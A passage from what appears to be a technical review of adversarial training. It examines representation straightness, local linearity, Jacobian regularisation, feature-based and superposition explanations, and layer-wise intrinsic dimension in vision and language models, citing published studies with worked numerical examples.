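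This is stronger evidence of a link than a correlation across trained networks, because the researchers changed straightness directly. Still, the benefit might come partly from the order of the frames, which only the straightness loss can use. Niu and colleagues write that their method achieves similar results to optimising for robustness directly, with less computation. But they compare it only with other methods that train without labels, not with adversarial training. They also tested no attack stronger than PGD.

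### Straight paths without robust training

Networks can also produce straighter paths without perturbed training. Toosi and Issa found slight straightening in ResNets trained to recognise actions in video clips. Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen (2025), in *Straightening of Natural Visual Sequences in Video DNNs*, followed this up by testing 19 action-recognition networks on 1,102 three-second videos, far more than the usual dozen. In convolutional networks, curvature tended to rise from the early to the middle layers and then fall, and in several of them it ended lower than in the pixels. None of the six transformers straightened the videos, and neither did two convolutional networks that process each frame separately and only pool the results.

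Zonneveld and colleagues attribute this to local processing in time. This explanation fits the results, but it makes them harder to compare with results for image classifiers. A convolution over time mixes neighbouring frames, and mixing alone cuts the moving dot's angle from 120 to 90 degrees. Some of the straightening may therefore come from smoothing over time, which a network that processes one frame at a time cannot do.

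Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token*, present CroBo, a vision transformer for robots. During training, 90% of a small crop of an image is hidden, and a decoder fills it in using a single vector that summarises the whole image. They measured curvature over the first 50 frames of videos from the standard DAVIS collection. It averaged 75.4 degrees for CroBo and 103.3 for DINOv2, a widely used model also trained without labels.

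CroBo was trained on frames from videos and DINOv2 on other data, so the training method may not account for the whole difference. Only a comparison with the pixel angle could show whether either model straightens the videos. DINOv2's average angle is above 90 degrees, so successive steps tend to cancel. By the noise formula, a perfectly straight path would produce DINOv2's average if each frame added independent jitter about 1.5 times as long as a step, and CroBo's average if the jitter were 0.7 times as long. The two models may therefore differ more in how much jitter their representations have than in how much they bend the path of the underlying motion.

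### Straight paths on a curved surface

Twelve short videos trace twelve curves through a manifold, and these curves can be straight even if the manifold is not. Take the surface

$$(x,y)\mapsto(x,\;y,\;xy),$$

and suppose that x is an object's position and y its size. If only one of them changes, the representation moves along a perfectly straight line, wherever on the surface it starts. If both change together, the path through (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 4) turns by about 30 degrees. The surface is saddle-shaped and has no flat part anywhere, but a test that varies one factor at a time would give it a perfect score.

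This matters for the digit videos of Niu and colleagues, which each contain one kind of geometric change. Natural videos mix several changes, but in uncontrolled proportions. Rendered videos in which two known factors change separately and then together would show whether adversarial training flattens the surface or only straightens some paths across it.

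## Testing whether the network responds linearly near an input

Local linearity concerns only the network's response around one image, whereas the straightness of a video's path also depends on the video. Some of the theory of adversarial training assumes that the Jacobian at an image accurately approximates the network's response to any perturbation within the attack budget.

### The error of the linear prediction

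The deviation from linearity is the size of the error in the Jacobian's prediction for an input change z:

$$D_i(z)=\|h_i(x+z)-h_i(x)-J(x)\,z\|.$$

A single ReLU unit shows where the error comes from. At x = 1.5, the unit max(0, x − 1) has a value of 0.5 and a slope of 1. Extrapolating along this slope gives the correct value, 0.1, for a step of −0.4. For a step of −1 it gives −0.5, but the unit's output can't go below 0, so the error is 0.5. The prediction is exact until x reaches 1, where the unit switches off, and the error then grows as x falls further below 1.

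A ReLU network joins many such units by linear maps. For any image, some units are on and the rest are off, and this combination is the image's activation pattern. Pixel space divides into cells, one for each pattern, and within a cell the network is exactly linear apart from a constant. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, write out what happens when the input crosses into a neighbouring cell and one unit switches off:

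$$J_{\text{new}} = J - c\,b^\top.$$

Here b is the gradient of the unit's input with respect to the pixels, and c is the response of the network's output to the unit. A switch therefore matters little if the later layers hardly use the unit.

A second measure counts the linear pieces that a straight line between two inputs passes through. Rescaling a layer leaves this count unchanged, but the count ignores how sharply the function bends. For example, a function whose slope alternates a thousand times between 1.00 and 1.01 along a line of length 1 ends only 0.005 from its linear prediction. A function that bends once, halfway along the same line, from a slope of 1 to −1 ends 1 away from its prediction.

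The deviation D takes the size of each bend into account but, like raw sensitivity, depends on the layer's scale. Dividing D by the actual change in the representation would remove this dependence. The resulting relative error is 100% for the single unit and a step of −1.

### The "too linear" explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, whereas researchers had earlier attributed them to extreme non-linearity. They pointed out that designers choose ReLUs and similar units because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and that designers tune even sigmoid networks to stay mostly in their nearly linear range.

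The clearest evidence in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" comes from classifiers with no hidden layers. One misclassified 99.9% of digit images when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another, trained to tell 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on altered ones. The paper predicts a tension between designing networks to be linear, which makes them easy to train, and using non-linear effects to resist attacks.

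These results do not show that a deep network is linear over the distance an attack covers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tests this along the line from an image to a version of it attacked with the fast gradient sign method. If a unit's input is a at one end of the line and b at the other, with opposite signs, the unit switches at a fraction a/(a − b) of the way along it. In the one-unit example, moving from 1.5 to 0.5 takes the unit's input from 0.5 to −0.5, so it switches halfway. Repeating this calculation layer by layer, inside each linear piece found so far, finds all of the network's linear pieces along the line.

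The researchers found many pieces on the line between an image and its attacked version, so the two do not lie in the same cell. On one of their datasets, the attack direction in a standard network crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a random direction. The lower quartile was 0.99, so on about a quarter of the lines the attack direction crossed no more pieces than the random one. The gradient at the image differed from the gradients on the other pieces of the line by an average of more than 250%.

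This rules out the literal claim that an image and its attacked version share a linear region. It is weaker evidence against the looser claim that the network is linear enough for a linear attack to work, because two gradients can differ greatly and still predict the same change in a given direction. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (1, 2.5) differ by 250% but predict the same change for a step along the first axis.

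The loss function may also inflate the difference if the gradients are those of the loss, as in the attack. With two classes, the loss gradient is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong class. If that probability rises from 1% to 50% along the line, the gradient grows 50-fold even when the class scores change linearly.

Networks trained for robustness were more linear, with up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input. The effect appeared with PGD training and was strongest with DiffAI, a method for training provably robust networks. This is hard to reconcile with the tension between linearity and robustness expected in 2014, but it fits the arithmetic behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples. An attack shifts a weighted sum of n inputs by εmn, which is small if the average weight magnitude m is small, so a linear map is vulnerable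 only if it is steep. The researchers leave open whether having fewer pieces contributes to robustness, results from it or shares a cause with it.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

In a linear classifier, adversarial training penalises steepness directly. Suppose the two classes are y = 1 and y = −1 and the score is w·x + b. As Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the worst perturbation within a maximum-norm budget can be written down exactly. It lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, so the loss under attack is

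$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)}\big).$$

This loss penalises the sum of the absolute weights, but the penalty shrinks for examples that the classifier already gets right with confidence.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, extend this idea to deep networks that are linear near each training image. They use the operator norm of the Jacobian, which is the largest output change that an input change of length 1 can cause:

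$$\|J\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|Jv\|_q.$$

With p = q = 2 this is the spectral norm. The power method finds it by starting from a random direction v and repeating two steps:

$$u\leftarrow \frac{Jv}{\|Jv\|_2},\qquad v\leftarrow \frac{J^\top u}{\|J^\top u\|_2}.$$

Each round turns v towards the directions that J stretches most. For example, if J doubles the first coordinate and divides the second by ten, one round turns v from the direction (1, 1) to the direction (4, 0.01), which is almost exactly the first axis. J stretches vectors along that axis by a factor of 2, which is its spectral norm.

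Roth and colleagues show that PGD performs the same calculation when the attack tries to move the class scores as far as possible from their clean values. Suppose the attack has reached the point x + εv. If the whole budget lies within one cell, running the network forward gives

$$f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)=\varepsilon Jv.$$

Computing the gradient then multiplies the normalised difference by Jᵀ, as in the second step of the power method. If the attack's step size is very large, the old position no longer matters, and projecting back into the budget puts the new point at distance ε from x in the new direction. One attack step is therefore one round of the power method. The largest score change that the attack can find is ε times the operator norm, so the training objective becomes

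$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[L(x,y)+\lambda\,\varepsilon\,\|J_f(x)\|_{p,q}\Big],$$

where λ sets the weight of the attack term. Roth and colleagues call the penalty data-dependent because it uses the Jacobian at the training images and puts no direct limit on the network elsewhere.

The proof covers a narrower case than ordinary adversarial training. It requires the budget to fit inside one cell, an infinite step size, and norms p and q chosen from 1, 2 and infinity. It also adds a separate term for the change in scores, whereas Mądry and colleagues train on the ordinary classification loss of the attacked image. With that loss, the attack pushes the scores in a direction set by the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, which need not be the direction in which the network stretches most.

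The first condition fails for standard networks because the line from an image to its attacked version crosses many cells. The equivalence can still hold approximately if the Jacobian changes little from one cell to the next, so Roth and colleagues measured how much it changes.

### Measurements at the last hidden layer

They trained versions of a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 using standard training, adversarial training, a direct penalty on the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image, or an older penalty on the spectral norm of each weight matrix. They tuned both penalties to bring clean accuracy near that of adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 93.5% for standard training, 83.6% for adversarial training with a Euclidean budget, 84.6% for the Jacobian penalty and 81.5% for the weight penalty.

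The Jacobian penalty made both the network and a wide ResNet as robust as adversarial training did across a range of attack sizes. The weight penalty added little robustness, partly because it limits the product of the layers' norms, which can far exceed the norm of the whole network when successive layers stretch different directions. These tests used ten-step attacks, but Roth and colleagues report that more steps gave the same conclusions. Penalising the Jacobian directly can therefore replace the attack used in adversarial training, even outside the exact conditions of the proof.

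They examined the Jacobian at the last hidden layer, just before the class scores. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both greatly reduced its singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. In all the trained networks, attacks lined up closely with the most stretched directions. This alignment weakened as the perturbation grew, as expected if the linear prediction gradually fails.

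They measured the deviation from linearity at the same layer, in random and adversarial directions. The adversarially trained network and the network with the Jacobian penalty both stayed close to their linear predictions up to roughly the size of the training budget, even in the adversarial direction. The standard network deviated much more. Its largest singular value grew as the input moved away from the image, while those of the other two networks stayed low.

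The deviation is measured in raw units, and adversarial training also weakens the network's response, so part of the difference may only reflect that weaker response. The activation patterns are better evidence, because rescaling doesn't affect them. Around test images, more units kept their state in the adversarially trained network than in the standard one, under both noise and attack. Around random points in pixel space, adversarial training made no difference. Adversarial training therefore seems to enlarge the cells, but only near real data.

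None of this shows how linearity changes with depth. Roth and colleagues measured the deviation at one hidden layer and pooled the activation patterns over the whole network, and the piece counts also describe whole networks. If the deviation is small at the last hidden layer, it is also small in the class scores, which are a linear function of that layer. Earlier layers could still deviate more, in directions that don't affect later layers.

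The relative error at each layer would be more informative than a count of pieces, if it were also measured in an untrained copy of the network. Each layer can only subdivide the pieces made by earlier layers, so a count based on activation patterns never falls with depth, even without training. The count alone would therefore not show whether deeper layers linearise the data.

### Hidden gradients

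A network can look robust only because the slope of its loss at an input points the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose an attack can move an image by up to 1 to the left or right, and the loss at the image is 0.1. To the left, the loss rises steadily to 0.2. To the right, it first dips, with a slope of −0.1, and then climbs to 5. A one-step attack follows the slope at the image, so it moves left, reaches a loss of only 0.2 and misses the far more damaging input on the right. The network is still vulnerable, but the gradient at the image doesn't reveal it, which researchers call gradient obfuscation.

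The deviation from linearity can expose the problem. In this example, the linear prediction for the right edge is 0, so it is off by 5. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, use the largest such error in the loss as their measure:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big|.$$

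They trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They then tested the networks with a strong attack that aims at every wrong class in turn:

| PGD steps in training | Typical size of γ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
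| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

Training with one or two attack steps produced a loss so jagged that the training attack failed, but a stronger attack still fooled the network on every image. From four steps on, the loss was nearly linear and more steps hardly changed the accuracy. This is a reason for caution about the survey of digit classifiers by Ismalej and colleagues, which used only single-step attacks. A small drop in accuracy under such attacks might mean that a network is robust or that its gradients are hidden.

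### Training for linearity

Adversarial training is slow because each training step needs several attack steps. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, a single attack step would find the worst case. Qin and colleagues therefore trained for linearity. Their starting point is a bound that follows directly from the definition of γ:

$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)|\;\le\;|\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

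An attack that adds a small perturbation δ to the input can raise the loss a lot only if the change predicted by the gradient is large or the loss deviates far from that linear prediction. "Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" adds both quantities to the ordinary loss as penalties, using a few gradient steps to find the δ with the largest deviation.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 4, a ResNet-152 trained with the linearity penalty classified 47.0% of 1,000 test images correctly under attack, compared with 39.7% after adversarial training. Training with the penalty needed two inner steps instead of 30 and took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. With a budget of 16, accuracy under attack was about 6% for both methods, while clean accuracy was 51.2% with the penalty and 64.1% with adversarial training.

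On CIFAR-10, much of the linearity penalty's benefit appeared only under stronger attacks. Under an ordinary attack, a 40-layer wide ResNet reached 55.3% accuracy with adversarial training and 55.0% with the linearity penalty. When the attack targeted every wrong class in turn, accuracy fell to 49.8% and 52.8%, respectively. Qin and colleagues suggest that even standard adversarial training may hide gradients to some degree.

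The most direct test of the penalty used two inner steps and left out the gradient term. It gave 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, whereas adversarial training with two steps gave 0%. This protection may not come from linearity itself, because the loss can be nonlinear even when the class scores are linear. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct class's score minus the other's. Suppose m is 2 and an attack lowers it by 4, with the scores changing perfectly linearly. The loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13, but a linear approximation at the original input predicts 0.60, an error of about 1.5. If the scores respond a tenth as strongly, m falls by 0.4 and the error is about 0.009, some 160 times smaller.

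Penalising γ therefore also makes the scores less sensitive. Qin and colleagues derive a related result, in which γ also limits the gradient term, up to an approximation error. The success of their method fits Roth and colleagues' account, in which the network needs a Jacobian that is small and stays small across the budget, but it doesn't show that linearity would help a network with a large Jacobian. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' finding that adversarial training reduces the curvature of the loss doesn't show this either.

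### Decision boundaries and activation boundaries

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs that receive the same score for both. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't move the boundary, so its curvature doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It doesn't depend on the loss function either. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this curvature for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. For each test image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. They computed the boundary's principal curvatures at these points.

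Adversarial training flattened the boundaries, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The flattening was greater in the directions found by the attack than in random ones, and Paiton and colleagues conclude that boundaries close to the images flatten more than distant ones. This agrees with the activation patterns, which adversarial training changed only near real data.

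Adversarial training pushes boundaries outward, which may account for some of the flattening. If a circular boundary around an image moves out to twice the distance, its curvature halves even though it is just as round. Multiplying each curvature by the distance to the boundary would separate the effect of distance from a change in shape. A flat boundary also doesn't guarantee a linear response. If the difference between two scores is (w·x)³, the boundary is flat, but the scores are far from linear.

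The method suits smooth networks. In a ReLU network, the boundary is made of flat facets joined at creases, so its curvature is zero inside each facet and undefined at the creases. Paiton and colleagues leave such networks to future work. Their measurements describe whole networks, so they don't show which layers the flattening arises in.

Johnson and Rim use the activation pattern to replace the search for an attack. For a given image, a ReLU layer removes the negative part of its input vector a. If v is a vector of length 1 in the direction of that negative part, the layer's output is

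$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a)=a-v\,(v\cdot a).$$

For a = (3, −4), v is (0, −1) and the output is (3, 0). Multiplying v by the transposed weight matrices of the earlier layers gives a direction in pixel space, one for each hidden layer. Training then penalises the network's response along these few directions, without computing a gradient with respect to the input. The formula reproduces the layer's output for this image but usually not its Jacobian, because a real ReLU layer blocks small changes to each inactive unit separately. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether these directions matter for attacks.

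On MNIST, removing the components along these directions from a set of attacks cut their success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%. Networks trained with the penalty matched 40-step PGD training for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's Euclidean length, and three-step PGD training for perturbations of up to 2%. PGD training was better for larger perturbations, which Johnson and Rim attribute to perturbations leaving the region that the expansion describes.

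These budgets are very small. An entirely white digit image has a Euclidean length of 28, so 2% of an image's length is at most 0.56. By comparison, the maximum-norm budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used on digits allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 8.4.

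## Explaining what adversarial training changes

Adversarial training shifts some measures in the direction the hypothesis predicts for deeper layers and others in the opposite direction. As predicted, video paths become straighter, and the network's response near an image becomes closer to linear. Contrary to the hypothesis, related classes move closer together, images within a class stay more distinct, and distant layers become more alike. Class separability still rises with depth, and mainly its overall level changes. Perturbations are much smaller when they reach the late layers, but they can still grow there. There is too little evidence on flatness to tell which way it shifts.

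An explanation has to account for this mixture, and it is only useful if some result could contradict it.

### A constraint on the whole network only

The loss in adversarial training depends only on the network's output, so it does not determine which layers counter an attack. A network can therefore weaken attacks in its early layers while its later layers stay sensitive, which would explain the fragile later layers that Kumari and colleagues found.

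Early layers can make later damping impossible, although the loss does not require the early layers to do any damping themselves. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, a signal s and a fragile quantity n that an attack can change. If the first layer outputs only s + n, no later layer can distinguish an attack from a change in the signal. If it outputs s and n separately, any later layer can discard n. Training therefore has to stop the early layers from mixing s and n, even if the damping happens later.

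If the training objective does not specify which layers must provide robustness, those layers should vary with the training conditions. Siddiqui and Breuel found that later modules mattered more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. They attribute this partly to the later modules holding most of the parameters, so that the first modules alone cannot make the network robust. Zhang and colleagues' network became robust with its first seven layers frozen, which also fits this prediction.

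This explanation's main weakness is that it fits almost any profile over depth. It would be less plausible if rear parts were robust at every layer without being trained for it, because the objective would then impose more than the explanation allows. Kumari and colleagues found the opposite, although their comparison depends on the size of the internal budget.

The explanation could also cover straightness. Successive video frames differ by far more than an attack budget, but small irregularities between them can bend a path a great deal. By the noise formula for paths, jitter a quarter as long as a step makes a straight path turn by 34 degrees. A network that damps such irregularities will have straighter paths even if it represents the underlying motion in the same way. Networks with a noisy model of V1 are robust without having straight paths, but they add jitter of their own. If damping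 is the whole explanation, the difference in straightness between standard and adversarially trained networks should shrink on rendered videos with smooth motion and no pixel noise.

### Predictive but fragile features

Adversarial training may also change which properties of an image the network uses. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which adversarial training must change which features are used. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

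With p = 0.95, d = 100 and η = 0.2, a single weak feature has the right sign only 58% of the time. The average of all 100 also has mean 0.2y, but its standard deviation is only 0.1, so it has the right sign 97.7% of the time. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.4, shifting each weak feature by 0.4 against the label gives their average a mean of −0.2y, so it has the right sign only 2.3% of the time. The same attack moves a correct strong feature from 1 to 0.6 without changing its sign.

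| Features the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak features only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Sign of the strong feature only | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Both, weighted for the best clean accuracy | 99.2% | 9.8% |

No classifier can escape this trade-off. After the attack, an example with a correct strong feature and reversed weak features looks exactly like a clean example of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. To exceed 95% on clean data, a classifier has to follow the weak features in some of these cases, and it then misclassifies the attacked examples that look the same. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an error rate of δ on clean data has an accuracy of at most

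$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η. With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% limits accuracy under attack to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%.

They also show that the training method determines which solution a linear classifier reaches. If η is at least 4/√d, standard training gives more than 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of p both on clean data and under attack, for any attack budget below 1.

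This example has no layers, so it implies nothing about depth. It does imply that removing fragile features from the data should make standard training behave more like adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues confirmed this for linear classifiers on MNIST. Standard training on only the pixels that correlate well with the label produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

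In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) removed the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, from the CIFAR-10 training images. They then measured how far test images had to move in those frequencies before the predicted class changed. This distance grew greatly, even when they trained a network on the original images first and then on the filtered ones for a few more epochs. They also swapped the low and high frequencies of every training image. On MNIST and ImageNet, the directions in which the networks were sensitive largely swapped too, so these directions depend on the data and not just the architecture.

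Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found that, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary most in the high frequencies, where it was already much larger than the training perturbations. Attacks during training could not have exploited those directions on their own, so the simplest version of the explanation doesn't account for this increase. They explain it by showing that small changes to the training images in some directions can make a network suddenly insensitive in perpendicular directions. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove more than the features that an attack can reverse.

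The strongest objection to the view that adversarial training simply discards features is that robust networks retain much information about the image. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, started from the finding that one can almost reconstruct an image from a robust network's representation. They froze networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and fitted new linear classifiers for other tasks. Adversarially trained networks did better than standard ones on tasks sufficiently different from the original, and their advantage grew with the difference. If adversarial training only discarded features, one would expect the standard networks to do better on these tasks.

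The features that adversarial training discards may be useful mostly for the original classes, while broad properties such as colour and shape survive. If so, the transfer results support the untangling hypothesis, since they suggest that factors other than class become easier to read linearly near the output. But robust features are not always good ones. Terzi and colleagues note that green is strongly associated with frogs in CIFAR-10, and a small perturbation cannot easily change colour.

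Real features also don't divide as neatly as those in the example. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that a fragile feature, such as the texture of a dog's nose, can be part of a robust feature, such as the shape of the whole dog. If so, a network cannot drop one without affecting the other. Tanner et al. (2025), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, also found directions that a classifier can defend without losing accuracy. The example of the weak features shows that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs.

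### Cleaning features instead of dropping them

In *Feature Purification* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li propose that adversarial training mainly cleans up features that the network has already learned. They assume that each input is a sum of a few features from a long list, plus noise:

$$x = Mz + \xi.$$

The columns M_j of the matrix M are the features, z is mostly zeros, and ξ is the noise. In the form that *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) gives, the weights of a hidden neuron after standard training are

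$$w = \Theta(1)\,M_j + \sum_{j'\ne j}\Theta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right) M_{j'}.$$

The neuron has learned one feature well, but has also picked up a tiny amount of every other feature. Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum of these tiny amounts a dense mixture.

A made-up example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose there are 10,000 perpendicular features, and the neuron has a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0.01 on each of the others. A clean input contains ten features of size 1, so the small weights contribute at most 0.1 to the neuron's output. An attack that adds 0.005 of every feature changes the output by about 0.5, although the perturbation is only 16% as long as the input. A random perturbation of the same length typically changes it by about 0.007.

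Once training has removed the mixture, the same attack moves the neuron by only 0.005. An attacker has to add a substantial amount of the neuron's own feature to move it further. The theory therefore predicts that attacks on standard networks spread over many features, while attacks on adversarially trained networks look more like parts of real images. Pictures of perturbations for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. In the theory, purification changes the weights only locally and occurs regardless of the attack algorithm used in training.

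The two explanations make different predictions about clean accuracy. Dropping predictive features lowers clean accuracy, but removing a mixture that contributes little on clean inputs does not have to. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which suggests that purification explains at most part of its effect. The purification theory also makes no clear prediction about depth, because every layer could contain dense mixtures.

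A related idea links adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, and that their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, report a correlation of about 0.99 between the two in toy models.

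*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making models abandon fragile features, which leaves fewer features sharing the same dimensions. In its experiments, adversarially trained models consistently dropped more features than standard ones. The dropped features interfered more with others on average, and the remaining ones tended to form pairs pointing in opposite directions, which keeps interference low.

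Larger networks don't always follow this pattern. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) applied PGD training to networks ranging from a single hidden layer to a ResNet-18 and estimated how many features each one used. In networks with little capacity, stronger attacks during training reduced the number of features, but as capacity grew, the effect shifted towards an increase. This contradicts the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. Adversarial training may still remove fragile features, since a large network could replace each one with several robust ones. The estimates also pool clean and attacked images, so some of the increase may come from the attacks themselves. To settle the question, researchers would have to track individual features during training and test how predictive and how fragile each one is.

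### Perturbations on and off the data manifold

An attack can move an input along the data manifold, towards another plausible input, or off the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) showed in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but that others exist on it. Models that were more robust to the on-manifold examples were also more accurate on new clean data.

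Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) use a stronger version of this idea in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, revised in 2025 as *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*. They assume that training on off-manifold examples improves robustness and training on on-manifold examples improves clean accuracy. They wanted to explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy in vision models but maintains or slightly raises it in language encoders such as BERT, which turn a text into a vector for tasks like classification.

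Their explanation is that the balance depends on a layer's intrinsic dimension relative to its width. If the data have few dimensions in a wide layer, most directions lead off the manifold, so most perturbations do too. They estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and divided it by the number of neurons. To measure how far attacked inputs lie from the manifold, they kept the k main directions of variance in each layer, the columns of U_k, and computed what these directions miss:

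$$e = \bar h_i(x) - U_k U_k^\top\, \bar h_i(x),$$

where h̄_i(x) is the normalised representation. A large e marks an input as off-manifold.

In BERT and the similar encoder RoBERTa, relative dimension fell with depth, and attacked texts moved further off the manifold. In three vision models (ViT, DeiT and VGG-13) and three language models that generate text (LLaMA-2, Vicuna and Mistral), relative dimension rose with depth, and attacked inputs lay furthest off the manifold in early layers. In four of these six models, the distance peaked slightly after the first layer. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that an attack needs a few layers to reach the single vector they measured.

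If the explanation is right, the best layer to perturb in training is the one with the lowest relative dimension, which is the last layer in the two encoders. Altinisik and colleagues froze everything before that layer and trained only the classifier on top, using perturbed representations. The table compares this with FreeLB++, which perturbs the first layer. It shows average accuracy under three attacks that replace words in news articles (AG News) or reviews (IMDB and Yelp):

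| Model and dataset | Standard training | First layer perturbed | Last layer perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 34.2% | 47.1% | 73.5% |
| BERT, IMDB | 8.7% | 32.6% | 67.4% |
| BERT, Yelp | 8.0% | 10.6% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 30.5% | 55.8% | 76.9% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 3.8% | 18.1% | 72.9% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 15.7% | 39.9% | 82.6% |

Perturbing the last layer kept clean accuracy within half a point of standard training or above it. In BERT on Yelp, perturbing deeper layers produced greater robustness. Training only the last layer of a vision transformer or LLaMA-2 in this way left the model about as fragile as standard training did.

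These results also bear on the whole-network constraint. If a new classifier can make BERT robust while all earlier layers stay frozen, the class must still be linearly decodable from the representations of attacked texts. A new classifier apparently can't do the same for the vision transformer, where earlier layers may already have mixed the attack with the signal.

These gains may overstate robustness, however. Word-replacement attacks choose edits based on how the model's scores change, so a classifier whose scores barely respond could make the search fail without being robust. The gains were much smaller on AdvGLUE, a benchmark of ready-made attacks on other language tasks, where BERT rose from 39.5% to 45.1% and RoBERTa from 27.5% to 39.6%.

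The measure of dimension also has problems. VGG-13's layers narrow with depth, which can raise the relative dimension even when the intrinsic dimension falls. For example, if the intrinsic dimension falls from 100 in a layer of 100,000 neurons to 10 in a layer of 500, the relative dimension rises twentyfold. The projection error measures distance from a flat subspace, but Ansuini and colleagues' results suggest that the manifold fills very little of that subspace, so a perturbation could leave the manifold while staying inside the subspace.

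Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, raise the more basic objection that an attack can succeed without leaving the manifold. Their approximately on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. Altinisik and colleagues could reply that their claim is about which examples are useful for training, and that strong attacks are not necessarily among them.

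The comparison between vision and language models is weak evidence that dimension plays a causal role, because these models also differ in data, task and type of attack. Within BERT, the deepest layer also has the lowest relative dimension, so either depth or dimension could explain the result. The slides for *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* provide better evidence. They report that layers with lower dimension also gave better robustness in LLaMA-2 and VGG, where dimension changes with depth in the opposite direction from BERT. Even so, the explanation predicts how much a model gains from perturbing a given layer, but gives little information about how the training then reshapes the representations.

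Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also use dimension to explain adversarial examples, but without considering layers. They studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. They argue that such a large set lies close to every image, so a small perturbation can move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust.

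The sampling method may account for part of this link. Salvatore and colleagues found members of the set by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident. A small change to the noise is enough to make a fragile network confident, so the samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in nearly every dimension. The high dimension may therefore be a result of fragility rather than its cause. The confidence threshold also affects the networks differently, because robust networks typically have only 60% to 70% confidence in images they classify correctly.

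### Lower accuracy, noise and regularisation

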